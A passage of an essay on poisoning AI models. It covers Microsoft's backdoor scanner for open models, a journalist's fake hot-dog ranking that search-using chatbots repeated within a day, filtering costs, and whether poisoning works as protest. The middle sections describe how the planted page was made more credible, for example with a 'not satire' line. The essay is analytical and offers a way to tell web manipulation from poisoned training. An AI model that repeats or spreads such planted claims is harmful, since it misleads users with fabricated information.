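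Many small organisations download open models trained by others. They can't trace a fault through training data they have never seen, and they can't afford to repeat the pretraining. Microsoft's scanner could warn them, but it doesn't repair the model. If it flags a model, their main option is to discard it, according to AI News. Discarding it is only a nuisance as long as another open model can do the job.

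### The hot-dog champion

Schneier classified a hot-dog ranking by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain as poisoned training data. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain says that some chatbots search the internet when they lack information, and that he deliberately exploited this. The page, on his personal website, described a championship in South Dakota that never took place.

The trick worked within a day because nobody had to train a model. The obscure subject also helped. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that practically nobody had been searching for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the false page had no real competition. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that AI is much more reliable on questions such as what Plato's main ideas were, where countless sources agree.

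The answers also changed as fast as the web did. At first, some chatbots' answers included a warning that the ranking might be a joke. Germain added a line to the page saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious. A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival ranking but did not replace him at the top, probably because other websites had by then repeated Germain's claim, if only to debunk it. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the chatbot Grok was describing the ranking as a deliberate fake by 25 February, a week after the BBC article.

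None of this is evidence of a damaged model, since the weights never changed. To tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, a user can ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it almost certainly came from a web page and not from training.

This kind of manipulation can still do more immediate harm than most poisoning. Germain found companies using it to promote medical products and financial services, and cited a study in which ChatGPT often relied on pages where a company ranked itself first. Google says its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam, and OpenAI says it acts against covert attempts to influence its tools. Either company can correct an answer by ignoring the page it came from, but someone can put up another page in 20 minutes.

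### Costs that remain when an attack fails

A failed attack can still cost developers money, and for some campaigners, such as the makers of Nightshade, that is enough. Tanner, Vered and Cadman compare poisoning to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, which also work by making it expensive to carry on as before. On this view, it hardly matters whether a model gets worse, as long as companies find it cheaper to negotiate with the people whose work they use.

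Filtering is probably much cheaper than licensing, which weakens this argument. At two cents per processor hour, running the SynthSentry filter on 15 trillion tokens would cost $420,000 to $800,000, less than a tenth of the training cost estimated above. The money would also go to engineers and computing companies rather than to writers or artists.

In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that these tactics amount to resistance. Tools such as Glaze protect only the artists who know about and use them, and developers can adapt. Manipulating the instructions given to a chatbot usually affects a single user until the company fixes the weakness. Wilkowski argues that AI threatens creative work because it keeps getting better and more efficient, which these attacks don't change, and that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes.

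Poisoning also harms people the campaigners have no quarrel with. Running a filter costs a small developer less because it has less text to check, but designing the filter and keeping it up to date takes about as much work as it does for a large one. A specialist team that costs $1 million a year is a minor expense for a company that spends billions, but it could put a start-up out of business. Stricter filtering against poison may also discard unusual writing on obscure subjects, and with it some of the rare knowledge that model collapse threatens.

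Website owners have their own reasons to keep crawlers out, including the cost of serving them and the loss of visitors. Germain says Google now sends up to 70% less traffic to websites for certain kinds of search. But a site that blocks every crawler also blocks archives, academic researchers and small search engines. Large AI companies can pay for access to new pages, which most researchers can't.

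People who have spread faulty code and invented facts across the web can't easily remove them, and a programmer or patient who finds one through a search engine can't know that it was meant for a machine. Campaigners can fairly answer that AI companies burdened everyone else first, and that strikes inconvenience bystanders too. A strike, however, usually ends when the employer gives in, and the strikers can go back to work the next day.
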